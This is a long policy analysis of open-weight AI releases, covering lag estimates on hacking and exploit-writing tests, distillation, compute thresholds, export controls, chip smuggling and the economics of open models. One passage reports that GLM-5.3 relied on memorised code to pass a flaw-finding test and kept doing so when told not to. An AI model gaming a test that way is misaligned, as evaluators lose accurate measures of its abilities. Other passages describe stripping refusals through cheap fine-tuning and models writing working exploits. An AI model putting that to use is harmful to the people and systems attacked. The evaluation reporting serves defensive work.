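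The two surveys' results are also hard to reconcile. Members of the first panel said the yearly risk would be 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists. By the time Parry and colleagues questioned their forecasters, o3 had done so, yet the median estimate was still 0.3%. The surveys questioned different people, but the second also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, which should have raised its estimate if anything. People may react more strongly to an imagined breakthrough than to one that has happened without a disaster.

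Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% of participants succeeded with models and 5% without, they gave a median of 0.7%. They saw novices' laboratory skills as only one part of the risk. This is reasonable, since an attacker also needs a motive, materials and a way to avoid being caught.

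The forecasters also disagreed widely, which a median does not show. In the first round of the second survey, a quarter put the yearly risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. Events are unlikely to show who was right, because even if the true risk were 1.5%, there would be a 98.5% chance of no such epidemic in 2028. Forecasts of trial results are easier to check. The same forecasters expect 7% of novices with models to complete the core tasks if someone repeats the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

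## How quickly open models catch up with restricted ones

In their lower estimate of epidemic risk, the forecasters assumed that the most capable models would stay closed. A developer can keep its own model closed, but it cannot stop another company from publishing an equally capable one. Restriction therefore works mainly during the capability lag, the time until people can download an equivalent model.

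UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats the lag between restricted and open models as time to prepare. While only trusted users have the strongest model, software companies can use it to find and fix flaws in their own products. A lag of several months is therefore more useful against cyberattacks than against a new virus, for which a vaccine could take years.

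### How researchers measure the lag

To measure the lag, researchers give open and closed models the same tests and compare an open model's release date with that of the first closed model to score at least as high. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* applies this method to an index of general ability compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, 3.4 months after OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached that level. But the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60, and the 3.4-month lag can't be used to predict how long an open model would take to match it.

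The method only covers capability levels that open models have already reached, so it can miss a sudden advance by a closed developer. In April 2026, UK AISI saw two of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever recorded, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It warned that its estimate of the lag could not be used to predict whether open models would make similar jumps.

The measured lag also depends on the choice of dates. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but, Axios reports, held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Two weeks is more than a tenth of a lag of about four months. Closed developers may also use a model internally before they announce it, which would make the measured lag shorter than the real one.

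### Measurements from three to ten months

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, uses an index that combines many tests to measure how far open models lag behind restricted ones overall. In October 2025 it put the average lag at three months, or about seven points on the index. For the period since January 2026, it puts the lag at four months, or eight points.

UK AISI tested only hacking ability. It gave 70 short tasks to GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with five attempts per model at each task. The easiest tasks suit a data analyst with little security experience, while the eight hardest usually require a specialist with ten years' practice. The models also attacked simulated company networks, including one called "The Last Ones", where an attacker must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines. UK AISI estimates this would take a human expert 20 hours.

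Two later results come from Epoch AI. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 on an index of hacking ability. *Open-weight models* lists a test in which models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

| Test | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Epoch AI, October 2025 | The leading ones, on average | 3 months |
| General ability, Epoch AI, since January 2026 | The leading ones, on average | 4 months |
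| Furniture assembly, Epoch AI | The leading ones | About 7 months |
| Hacking, UK AISI's internal tests | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Short hacking tasks, UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | 4 and 5 months |
| Simulated networks, UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Hacking index, Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The general lag grew by a month between Epoch AI's two estimates, while the lag in UK AISI's hacking tests shrank. Neither change is large enough to establish a trend. UK AISI gives less weight to its simulated networks than to the short tasks because it has fewer of them, and because it couldn't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. UK AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* used other organisations' data and put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months.

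UK AISI also warns against inferring the lag in other abilities from its hacking results. The furniture test supports this, since open models were much further behind on it than on the general index. None of these measurements covers biology.

### What distorts the comparison

Developers know which public tests reviewers will use and can train their models on similar problems. If they do, a model's score rises faster than its general ability, and the lag between open and restricted models looks shorter than it is.

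Memorisation can have the same effect. The security company Irregular hid flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that has memorised the original program can spot the altered lines without understanding why they are dangerous. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced memorised code even when Irregular told it not to. Irregular had seen closed models use memorised code too, so the effect on the lag is uncertain. But a later model has an advantage because its training data can include discussions of flaws that were still secret when earlier models were trained.

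Test conditions can also make open models look weaker than they are. Companies that host an open model may run a compressed version, and testers may not know how to get the best results from it. UK AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' results and thinks it slightly underestimated the models' capabilities.

The lag is shorter than any of these figures for attackers who can't get past a closed model's safeguards, because a weaker open model may be more useful to them than the closed one on the day it is released.

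### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI's own tests placed Kimi K3 close to the best closed models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American governments' AI institutes, reports a much wider gap in hacking. The institutes used ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs programs embedded in web pages. The model must turn each flaw it is given into a working attack, and it earns credit for each stage it completes.

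| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% on average |
| Average progress in "The Last Ones" (32 steps) | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |

The 76.2% figure comes from The Decoder's account of the assessment. K3 never reached the last stage of ExploitBench, where the attacker can run any code on the target, while the leading American models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

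K3 completed "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts, compared with six and seven times for the two most reliable closed models. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it a way in. The simulation had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

The assessment is preliminary. The way Moonshot AI hosted K3 limited which tests the institutes could run, and they based their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. Even so, the assessment shows that a high general score is weak evidence of a particular dangerous capability.

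### Had an open model matched Mythos Preview?

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model it restricted through Project Glasswing. If open-weight models trail restricted ones by the four to seven months UK AISI gives, one would match Mythos Preview's hacking ability between August and November 2026.

Anthropic's researchers say such a model arrived within that period. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes GLM-5.3 as able to build complete exploits by itself, like Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. Kumari also reports that on a private Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 took full control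 of the target program in 4% of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so others need to check these results. Government testers agree that GLM-5.3 is a large advance. Fasano and colleagues cite a September assessment by CAISI that ranked it the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that it was more than twice as capable as GLM-5.2 at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

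Broader tests place GLM-5.3 further behind. Barry's estimate implies a lag of six to seven months, which would put GLM-5.3, released in August, level with the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview. Irregular gave it 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents, and it completed three at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but closed models had begun to make the same kind of progress with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

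By about the end of August, an open model had probably matched Mythos Preview at turning known flaws into exploits, but not in its full range of hacking skills. GLM-5.3 was still the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index in mid-October. If open models stay six to seven months behind on that index, one should match Mythos Preview's score in October or November.

Keeping Mythos Preview restricted therefore gave defenders between four and five months before open models caught up at writing exploits. With the invented numbers from the earlier example, a five-month delay would prevent about $83 million of damage. That figure leaves out the later benefit of flaws that defenders repaired during the delay, which stay repaired after attackers catch up.

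Repairs can also help attackers, because a published fix shows where the flaw was. Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM-5.3 some security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model produced working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each, and the exploits needed only one click from the victim. Once attackers have such a model, defenders need to deliver patches almost as soon as they publish them, so they have to use part of the preparation time to speed up updates as well as to find flaws.

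### Distillation

One way to catch up is distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, the "teacher", and trains its own model, the "student", to produce similar answers. The developer can do this without the teacher's weights. The student learns from worked solutions to problems that it would otherwise have had to solve by trial and error, which saves computing power and the work of human experts. The student still needs to start from a good pretrained model, and it learns little about subjects that the questions don't cover.

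Anthropic has alleged that Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude in this way. Spreading the questions over many accounts gets around per-account limits and makes the pattern harder to notice. At only 100 questions a day each, 24,000 accounts would collect 2.4 million answers daily. The number of accounts does not show how much any model improved, and the developers might have achieved some of the improvement without Claude.

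Nvidia's July letter defends distillation as a technique. Developers often distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run, which is uncontroversial. DeepSeek, for example, made the version of R1 that runs on a personal computer by training a smaller model on the large one's answers. Anthropic objects to the use of false accounts to copy a competitor's model. A general ban on distillation would also prevent the ordinary uses, while a rule against fraud would be hard to enforce on a company in another country.

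A closed developer can check customers' identities, look for groups of accounts used to ask similar questions, and hide the model's reasoning. Each measure has a drawback for honest customers, who may value their privacy or need to see the reasoning.

Safeguards on a teacher model may also limit what its student can learn. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible explanation for K3's weak results in writing exploits. If the teacher refused to write exploits, the student would have few examples to copy. But the public evidence does not establish how much of K3's training came from other models.

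GLM-5.3 is harder to explain by distillation from Mythos Preview, because the public could not use that model. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's account that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from further training. In this training, the model practised in artificial environments and received rewards for success. Z.ai could have used other companies' models to build those environments, so its account does not rule out distillation. If the account is accurate, however, stopping distillation would slow open developers but not prevent them from catching up.

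### The cost of running the largest models

Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights compressed to about four and a half bits each. Holding them takes twenty Nvidia H100 processors, which would cost $500,000 at the roughly $25,000 per processor that Solaiman and colleagues assumed. The model also needs memory for the text it is working on, and servers usually hold eight processors each, so a buyer would more realistically need three servers with 24 processors. Those processors would cost $600,000, not including the rest of the servers. At two bytes per weight, a common format for training, the weights alone would need 70 processors.

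Customers of a hosting company avoid this expense because they pay by the amount of text processed. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated network costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices.

Size is a poor guide to which models are dangerous. GLM-5.3 has a base of 700 billion weights, a quarter of K3's, yet it wrote complete exploits in Anthropic's tests, while K3 wrote none in the government institutes' tests. Compressed as heavily as K3, it would take up about 390 gigabytes and fit on one server with eight processors. Kumari reports that Anthropic also tried a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, on a recently disclosed flaw in Chrome. The model used public information about that flaw and another known one to build a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, for $20.40 at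 Z.ai's prices.

The hardware barrier also falls over time, as developers get the same ability from smaller models. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models able to run on consumer graphics cards matched the leading models within a year. Epoch measured general performance, and hacking ability may take longer to match. If the same lag applied to hacking, someone with a good home computer could run a model as capable as Mythos Preview by about April 2027, with no hosting company to notice misuse.

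## How far control of compute limits dangerous development

A developer needs chips to train a model that matches a restricted one, and anyone who downloads that model needs chips to run it. Governments can therefore try to slow the spread of dangerous models by controlling chips, even when the data and weights are already public.

### Why chips are easier to control than files

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons why compute suits regulation. Large training runs are hard to hide because they often use thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power. Sellers can refuse to supply chips, whereas people can copy a leaked file without limit. Officials can count chips and measure how fast they calculate. Finally, a few firms dominate the main steps of production, from designing the chips to printing the finest circuits.

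Ownership of compute is also concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. China has received about 10% of the compute produced since 2022, including chips it makes itself, and Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main chipmaker, to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026.

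These advantages apply only to large quantities of compute. Nobody can tell from a power bill that someone is fine-tuning a model on one processor.

### Training, fine-tuning and running

A simple rule gives the approximate compute needed to train a language model:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and word fragments it trains on. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

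In *Deep Ignorance*, researchers fine-tuned a model with 6.9 billion weights on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology. That took 6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. One H100 running at a realistic 40% of its peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second would finish in about nine hours. OpenAI has not published how much compute it used to train GPT-4, but outside estimates put it at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, over a million times as much.

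| Task | FLOP | Time on one H100 | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the 6.9-billion-weight model | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 9 hours | 41 seconds |
| Fine-tuning Kimi K3 on the same text | at most 5 × 10²¹ | 146 days | 5 hours |
| Training the 6.9-billion-weight model from scratch | 2.3 × 10²² | 1.8 years | 21 hours |
| Training GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1,600 years | 2.1 years |

A US rule from November 2026 requires a licence for more than roughly 750 H100s in some cases. The times in the table don't account for memory, which matters for Kimi K3 because its weights would not fit on one processor.

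Running a model requires only the prediction step, which takes about 2 × parameters × tokens FLOP. An answer of 1,000 tokens from the smaller model takes about 1.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, roughly a millionth of what the fine-tuning took. A company that serves millions of people still needs large data centres, but a criminal group running a model for its own use does not. The group's main obstacle to running a very large model is having enough memory to hold it.

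### What a training threshold misses

A law that applies above a certain amount of training compute affects only a few companies, and officials can identify those companies before they release anything. The EU's threshold, for example, is 10²⁵ FLOP, half the estimated compute used to train GPT-4.

Fine-tuning takes far less compute than such a threshold. At the price per FLOP of the *Deep Ignorance* run, which cost $50, the gpt-oss study's hypothetical attacker with $1 million could buy about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, one-fortieth of the EU's figure. Someone could therefore remove a model's refusals and train it on hazardous material without coming near the threshold.

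Specialised models can also fall below the EU's compute threshold. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion weights, so training it on about 9 trillion letters of DNA took roughly 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a quarter of the threshold. Yet its developers withheld some data to prevent misuse. A much larger model trained only on legal contracts could exceed the threshold and be harmless.

A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as training methods improve. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. A model that takes 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁵ after one year and 2.5 × 10²⁴ after three. Distillation can reduce the compute needed further.

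According to Z.ai, GLM-5.3 is GLM-5.2's base model with further training. A regulator who counted only the compute used to train the base model would treat the two as equally dangerous, although GLM-5.3 is much better at developing exploits.

Regulators could lower the compute threshold each year to account for better training methods. But Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A falling threshold would soon cover universities and start-ups, most of them training harmless models. Thresholds are therefore more useful for deciding which models to test than which to forbid.

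### Export controls

The strongest attempt to control compute has been the American effort to keep advanced chips from China. The United States began restricting them in 2022 to protect its military and technological lead, not to stop criminals from misusing open models. The controls matter to open release because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models.

The United States has repeatedly changed its export rules for AI chips. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that officials tightened them in October 2023, after Nvidia had designed chips that fell just below the original limits. In January 2025, the Biden administration extended the licensing requirements worldwide. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that this rule also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models,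 but not open ones. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a powerful chip one generation behind its best. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments. The number of chips approved is therefore a poor measure of how much compute China has received.

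It is also hard to say how much the controls slowed Chinese developers. China's small share of the world's compute suggests that the controls had an effect, and Chinese open models trail closed American ones by some months. But American companies have more money and had a head start, and no one has separated these causes.

Kimi K3 doesn't settle the question either. The Standard's *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* reports that White House adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot AI had used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. If he is right, K3 is evidence that developers could get around the controls, but it doesn't show what they could build without those chips.

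### Smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The 660,000 figure would be about a third of China's AI compute.

The researchers estimated the total in two ways. First, they added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had gone missing or been diverted, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted that figure for false allegations and undiscovered smuggling. This gave a middle estimate of 530,000. Separately, they estimated the number of illicit dealers in China and how much each sold, which gave a middle estimate of 700,000. Averaging the two distributions produced a middle estimate closer to 700,000 because both have a long upper tail.

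Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the allegations. In one, American prosecutors accuse people connected with the server maker Super Micro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could count only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 might not all have reached China. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips.

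The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. If the known cases brought 200,000 H100-equivalents to China, the total smuggled would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80% and two million at a rate of 10%. Epoch AI's range for the detection rate includes both.

CNAS (2025), a Washington research organisation, had earlier estimated the number for 2024 at around 140,000 chips, close to Epoch AI's 169,000. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Epoch AI based its model of the dealers partly on CNAS's. Trade records offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China.

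Even modest chip smuggling matters if the aim is to keep a developer below a particular level of ability. One alleged case on Epoch AI's list involves about 10,000 H100s, enough to repeat GPT-4's training in about 58 days. A Chinese developer with that many chips could not keep up with the developers of the newest closed models, who have far more, but it could still have enough compute to build a dangerous model.

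Physical inspections have also been easier to evade than one would expect from the size and weight of chips. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* reports that Nvidia and Super Micro often left checks on buyers to local salespeople, who had an incentive to sell. In the Super Micro case, the accused allegedly used a hair dryer to remove labels from real servers and showed inspectors dummy servers.

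A chip that reports its location would be harder to fake. Nvidia has developed tracking software called Fleet Intelligence and said in late November 2026 that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use it. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. The act would require tracking or monitoring of exported chips. The defence bill had not passed by early December. Tracking would help with chips sold from now on, but not with those already in China.

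### Renting chips and checking customers

Developers can use chips without owning them. For several years, Chinese companies that could not legally buy certain processors could rent them in other countries. The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026) cites an estimate that Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of the data centre capacity in Johor, a Malaysian state next to Singapore.

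One remedy is to make cloud companies identify their customers, as banks do. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed that American providers verify foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalized the rule a year later, when President Trump took office and revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement.

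Congress then tried to bring cloud services under export law. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the department had not treated providing cloud computing as an export, so its powers over chips did not clearly extend to renting them. The House voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to change this, but Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers* reports that the bill had not passed the Senate by mid-November. The defence bill is expected to include similar limits on Chinese companies' remote access.

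The Commerce Department acted first, with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and regulates the chips going into a data centre rather than the cloud service itself. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows the data centre will give companies based in China, or in certain other countries under American arms embargoes, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that this equals about 750 H100s.

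Suppliers must also get records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns those customers. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the law presumes that the supplier knows about the forbidden use if the data centre won't provide enough information. Linked sites count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit just by splitting a cluster between two buildings. Most suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil.

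The limit is set at a good level for slowing frontier training. A company that stayed just under it would need about two years to repeat GPT-4's training run. The company could rent more processors at several unconnected sites, but this setup would be poorly suited to training one large model because the processors have to exchange results constantly.

Data centres already serving these customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, so the rule's full effect is not yet known. The Standard reported in early December that the rule had already largely cut off Chinese laboratories' access to newer chips. The department also maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited some of this renting. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), that may surprise many companies that thought they were obeying the law.

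These checks cover where a customer's owners are based, not what the customer is doing. Someone in London or Chicago could rent one H100 for nine hours and fine-tune a model on virology papers without triggering any of them. To catch that person, a cloud company would have to verify even its smallest customers and inspect what they were training, including the private work of hospitals and businesses. Identity checks could still discourage some criminals and help the police afterwards, but they would not affect anyone who owned a suitable processor.

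### Public compute

Some officials restrict compute, while others give it away, partly because universities can't study large models if a few companies own most of the chips. That same concentration makes it possible to control compute. Even modest research is expensive. At the same rate as the $50 fine-tuning run, training one of the models in *Deep Ignorance* from scratch would cost about $90,000, and the study needed several.

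The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024. It gives researchers, teachers and students computing time, data and models from public agencies and companies. MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource* reports that the pilot has supported more than 800 research projects with help from over 25 private partners. The NSF has chosen the San Diego Supercomputer Center to lead a permanent operations centre, but Congress has not yet established the programme in law.

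The NSF also announced $100 million for up to ten regional hubs. It plans to spend its share on coordination, staff and training, while states, universities, companies and charities contribute towards the machines, so how much compute scientists receive will depend on those partners. If the NSF instead spent all its money on hardware and divided it equally among ten hubs, each would get $10 million, enough to buy 400 H100s without servers.

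Ellen Zegura, who heads the NSF's computing directorate, said in FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda* that the agency would be "priced out" of the most powerful AI systems. She wants researchers to have access to systems one level down, close enough that a good idea tested on them could later work at full scale. That should be enough for many experiments on safeguards, but not for testing whether a method like GRAM works on the largest models.

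European programmes focus more on business. The EU's AI Factories offer start-ups and small firms free time on public supercomputers, and decide small requests faster than large ones. Britain's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips roughly comparable to H100s. It could repeat GPT-4's training in about three and a half months if it were used for nothing else, but many projects share it.

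Applicants generally describe their project and the computing time it needs, and reviewers judge whether the work is worthwhile and the request reasonable. This favours people who already know how to write such proposals and estimate their needs. Small firms and less wealthy universities may need technical help as well as processors, and the operations centre's tasks include training users.

The number of projects shows that people use NAIRR, but not how much it achieves. Some of the 800 projects might have found computing time elsewhere, and others might have failed even with plenty of it. A fairer test would compare what narrowly accepted and narrowly rejected applicants published or built over the next few years. If demand exceeded supply, the programme could make this comparison more reliable by drawing lots among equally good proposals.

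Reviewers already know who the applicants are and what they plan to do, so they could also ask about risk. They could not rely on the amount of compute requested, because a few hours on one processor are enough to train a small model on hazardous biology. They could require the few projects that use such material to work in a secure environment like the one Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund, and leave the rest to the ordinary review.

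## Measured benefits of open release

A university with publicly funded processors still needs a model it is allowed to run and modify. Open-weight models meet that need, and businesses now use them for much routine work. Most published figures come from organisations that want more openness, and some come from politicians who want to limit Chinese open models.

### Use and revenue

Open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but only about 4% of the revenue, according to *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026). Krikorian is the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which signed the July letter in favour of open weights.

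Business Standard (2026) reports that open-weight models processed nearly a third of the tokens on OpenRouter by late 2025. OpenRouter is an American marketplace that passes customers' requests to many companies' models, and it handles only about 1% of world spending on running AI models, according to MIT Sloan. Frank Nagle, who studied its records with Daniel Yue of Georgia Tech, told MIT Sloan that OpenRouter attracts people who are more willing to use open models, because its purpose is to let users switch between models.

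In Nagle and Yue's records, which run from May to September 2025, closed models processed close to 80% of the tokens and earned nearly 96% of the revenue. Open models therefore had about 20% of the use and 4% of the revenue. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* also pairs 4% with 20%, although it cites the same Mozilla report as Krikorian. The choice of figures affects how cheap open models look, because each group's relative price is its share of revenue divided by its share of tokens.

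| Records | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending | Price of closed models relative to open ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, May to September 2025 (Nagle and Yue) | 20% | 4% | 6 times |
| Mozilla's pairing | 33% | 4% | 12 times |
| Vercel, June 2026 | 29% | under 4% | about 10 times or more |

The last row comes from Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*. Vercel, a web-hosting company, also routes AI requests for customers who use both kinds of model. Its figures suggest Mozilla's pairing was roughly right by mid-2026, even if the two numbers describe different periods.

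Americans who use OpenRouter have moved further towards open models. In August 2026, 60% of their token requests went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, according to an investigation by two committees of the US House of Representatives, reported in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cites an estimate of 63% for Chinese models alone in early July, up from less than 10% a year earlier.

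The committees warn that such figures could greatly understate the use of Chinese models, since OpenRouter has no record of companies running their own copies. Nagle's point about OpenRouter's customers suggests that the figures may also overstate use, and nobody knows which error is larger. Counting tokens also gives extra weight to customers who run long automated jobs. Business Standard notes that open models led on OpenRouter in tokens but not in requests. The figures are therefore better evidence of rapid growth than of the level of use.

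A survey that Mozilla commissioned found that 79% of developers use open models, but only 51% have put one into a working product, compared with 63% for closed models. Mozilla puts the overall performance gap between open and closed models at 3%, but the gap is larger on harder tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests models on long autonomous tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% and the best open model scored 67.9% (Carey 2026, *Mozilla Report*).

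### Prices

The price of a million tokens from a model as good as GPT-4 has fallen from about $20 to about $0.40 in three years, and Mozilla credits open models with much of the drop. Any hosting company can sell an open model, so competition pushes its price towards the cost of running it, and closed developers have to respond. Meta's Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek's models cut prices sharply within a few months in 2024.

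The timing supports Mozilla's explanation, but chips and training methods also improved over those three years, and closed developers compete with one another. Nobody has separated these causes. If open models caused part of the fall, customers of closed models gained too, and that benefit would not appear in any count of open models' use.

Nagle and Yue estimated a different benefit, the money customers could still save by switching to open models. They looked for cases where people paid for a closed model even though an open one was cheaper and scored higher on tests. They estimated that moving all of that demand to open models would have cut average prices by over 70% and saved customers about $24.8 billion in 2025. These savings are hypothetical, and customers may have had reasons to stay that test scores don't measure, such as reliability or the trouble of switching.

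Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights reach $100 billion a year. As a rough comparison, the estimate is about a quarter of that, though it leaves out savings people had already made, price cuts by closed developers and all growth since 2025.

Supporters of open source published much of this research. Nagle presented the results in *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, on the website of the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy* (Nagle, 2025), on the same site, introduced an earlier review of the economic effects. Meta commissioned that review while it was publishing open models itself. The numbers may still be right, but few comparable studies come from people without a stake in open release.

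### Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor

The most detailed accounts of companies using open models come from critics of the practice. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on three American companies that use Chinese models. The two chairmen compare these models to the Huawei network equipment that Congress later paid $5 billion to remove, but they accept that businesses choose them because they are cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems. This admission is stronger evidence than the same claim from Mozilla would be, because it weakens the chairmen's own case.

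Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026) describes one that powers an assistant for about 80,000 conversations a day between guests and hosts, and another that summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. Airbnb told the House committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility".

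DoorDash, a food delivery company, reported using 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that had cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere, which develops the coding tool Cursor, made its Composer 2 model by training Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 further on code. The public learned this only after an outside developer recognised Kimi K2.5. Airbnb and DoorDash had never paid a Chinese developer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), so sales figures would not have included their use of Chinese models.

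The committees found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. Uren points out that they compared the prices of hosted services, not what a company spends to run a model itself. The 30-fold figure therefore doesn't describe Airbnb's savings. Pinterest's chief executive, Bill Ready, told investors that open models cost the company less than 8% of what comparable closed ones would, according to Semafor's *The secret ingredients powering AI chatbots*. He had an incentive to make Pinterest's costs look low, and he compared its actual spending with a hypothetical cost for closed models.

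If a business used a hosted service to summarise 250,000 cases a day, at 2,000 tokens each (an invented figure), it would process about 180 billion tokens a year. That would cost about $73,000 at $0.40 per million tokens, and about $2.2 million at 30 times the price. The saving is small for a company of Airbnb's size, and a cheap closed model might have provided part of it.

The committees picked companies they already knew to be using Chinese models, so the cases show what is possible but not what is typical. They also give little evidence of what the companies would have done without public weights. Airbnb could probably have bought hosted fine-tuning from a closed developer, though with less choice of method. Anysphere would have had a harder time, because the developers of the best closed models sell coding tools that compete with Cursor.

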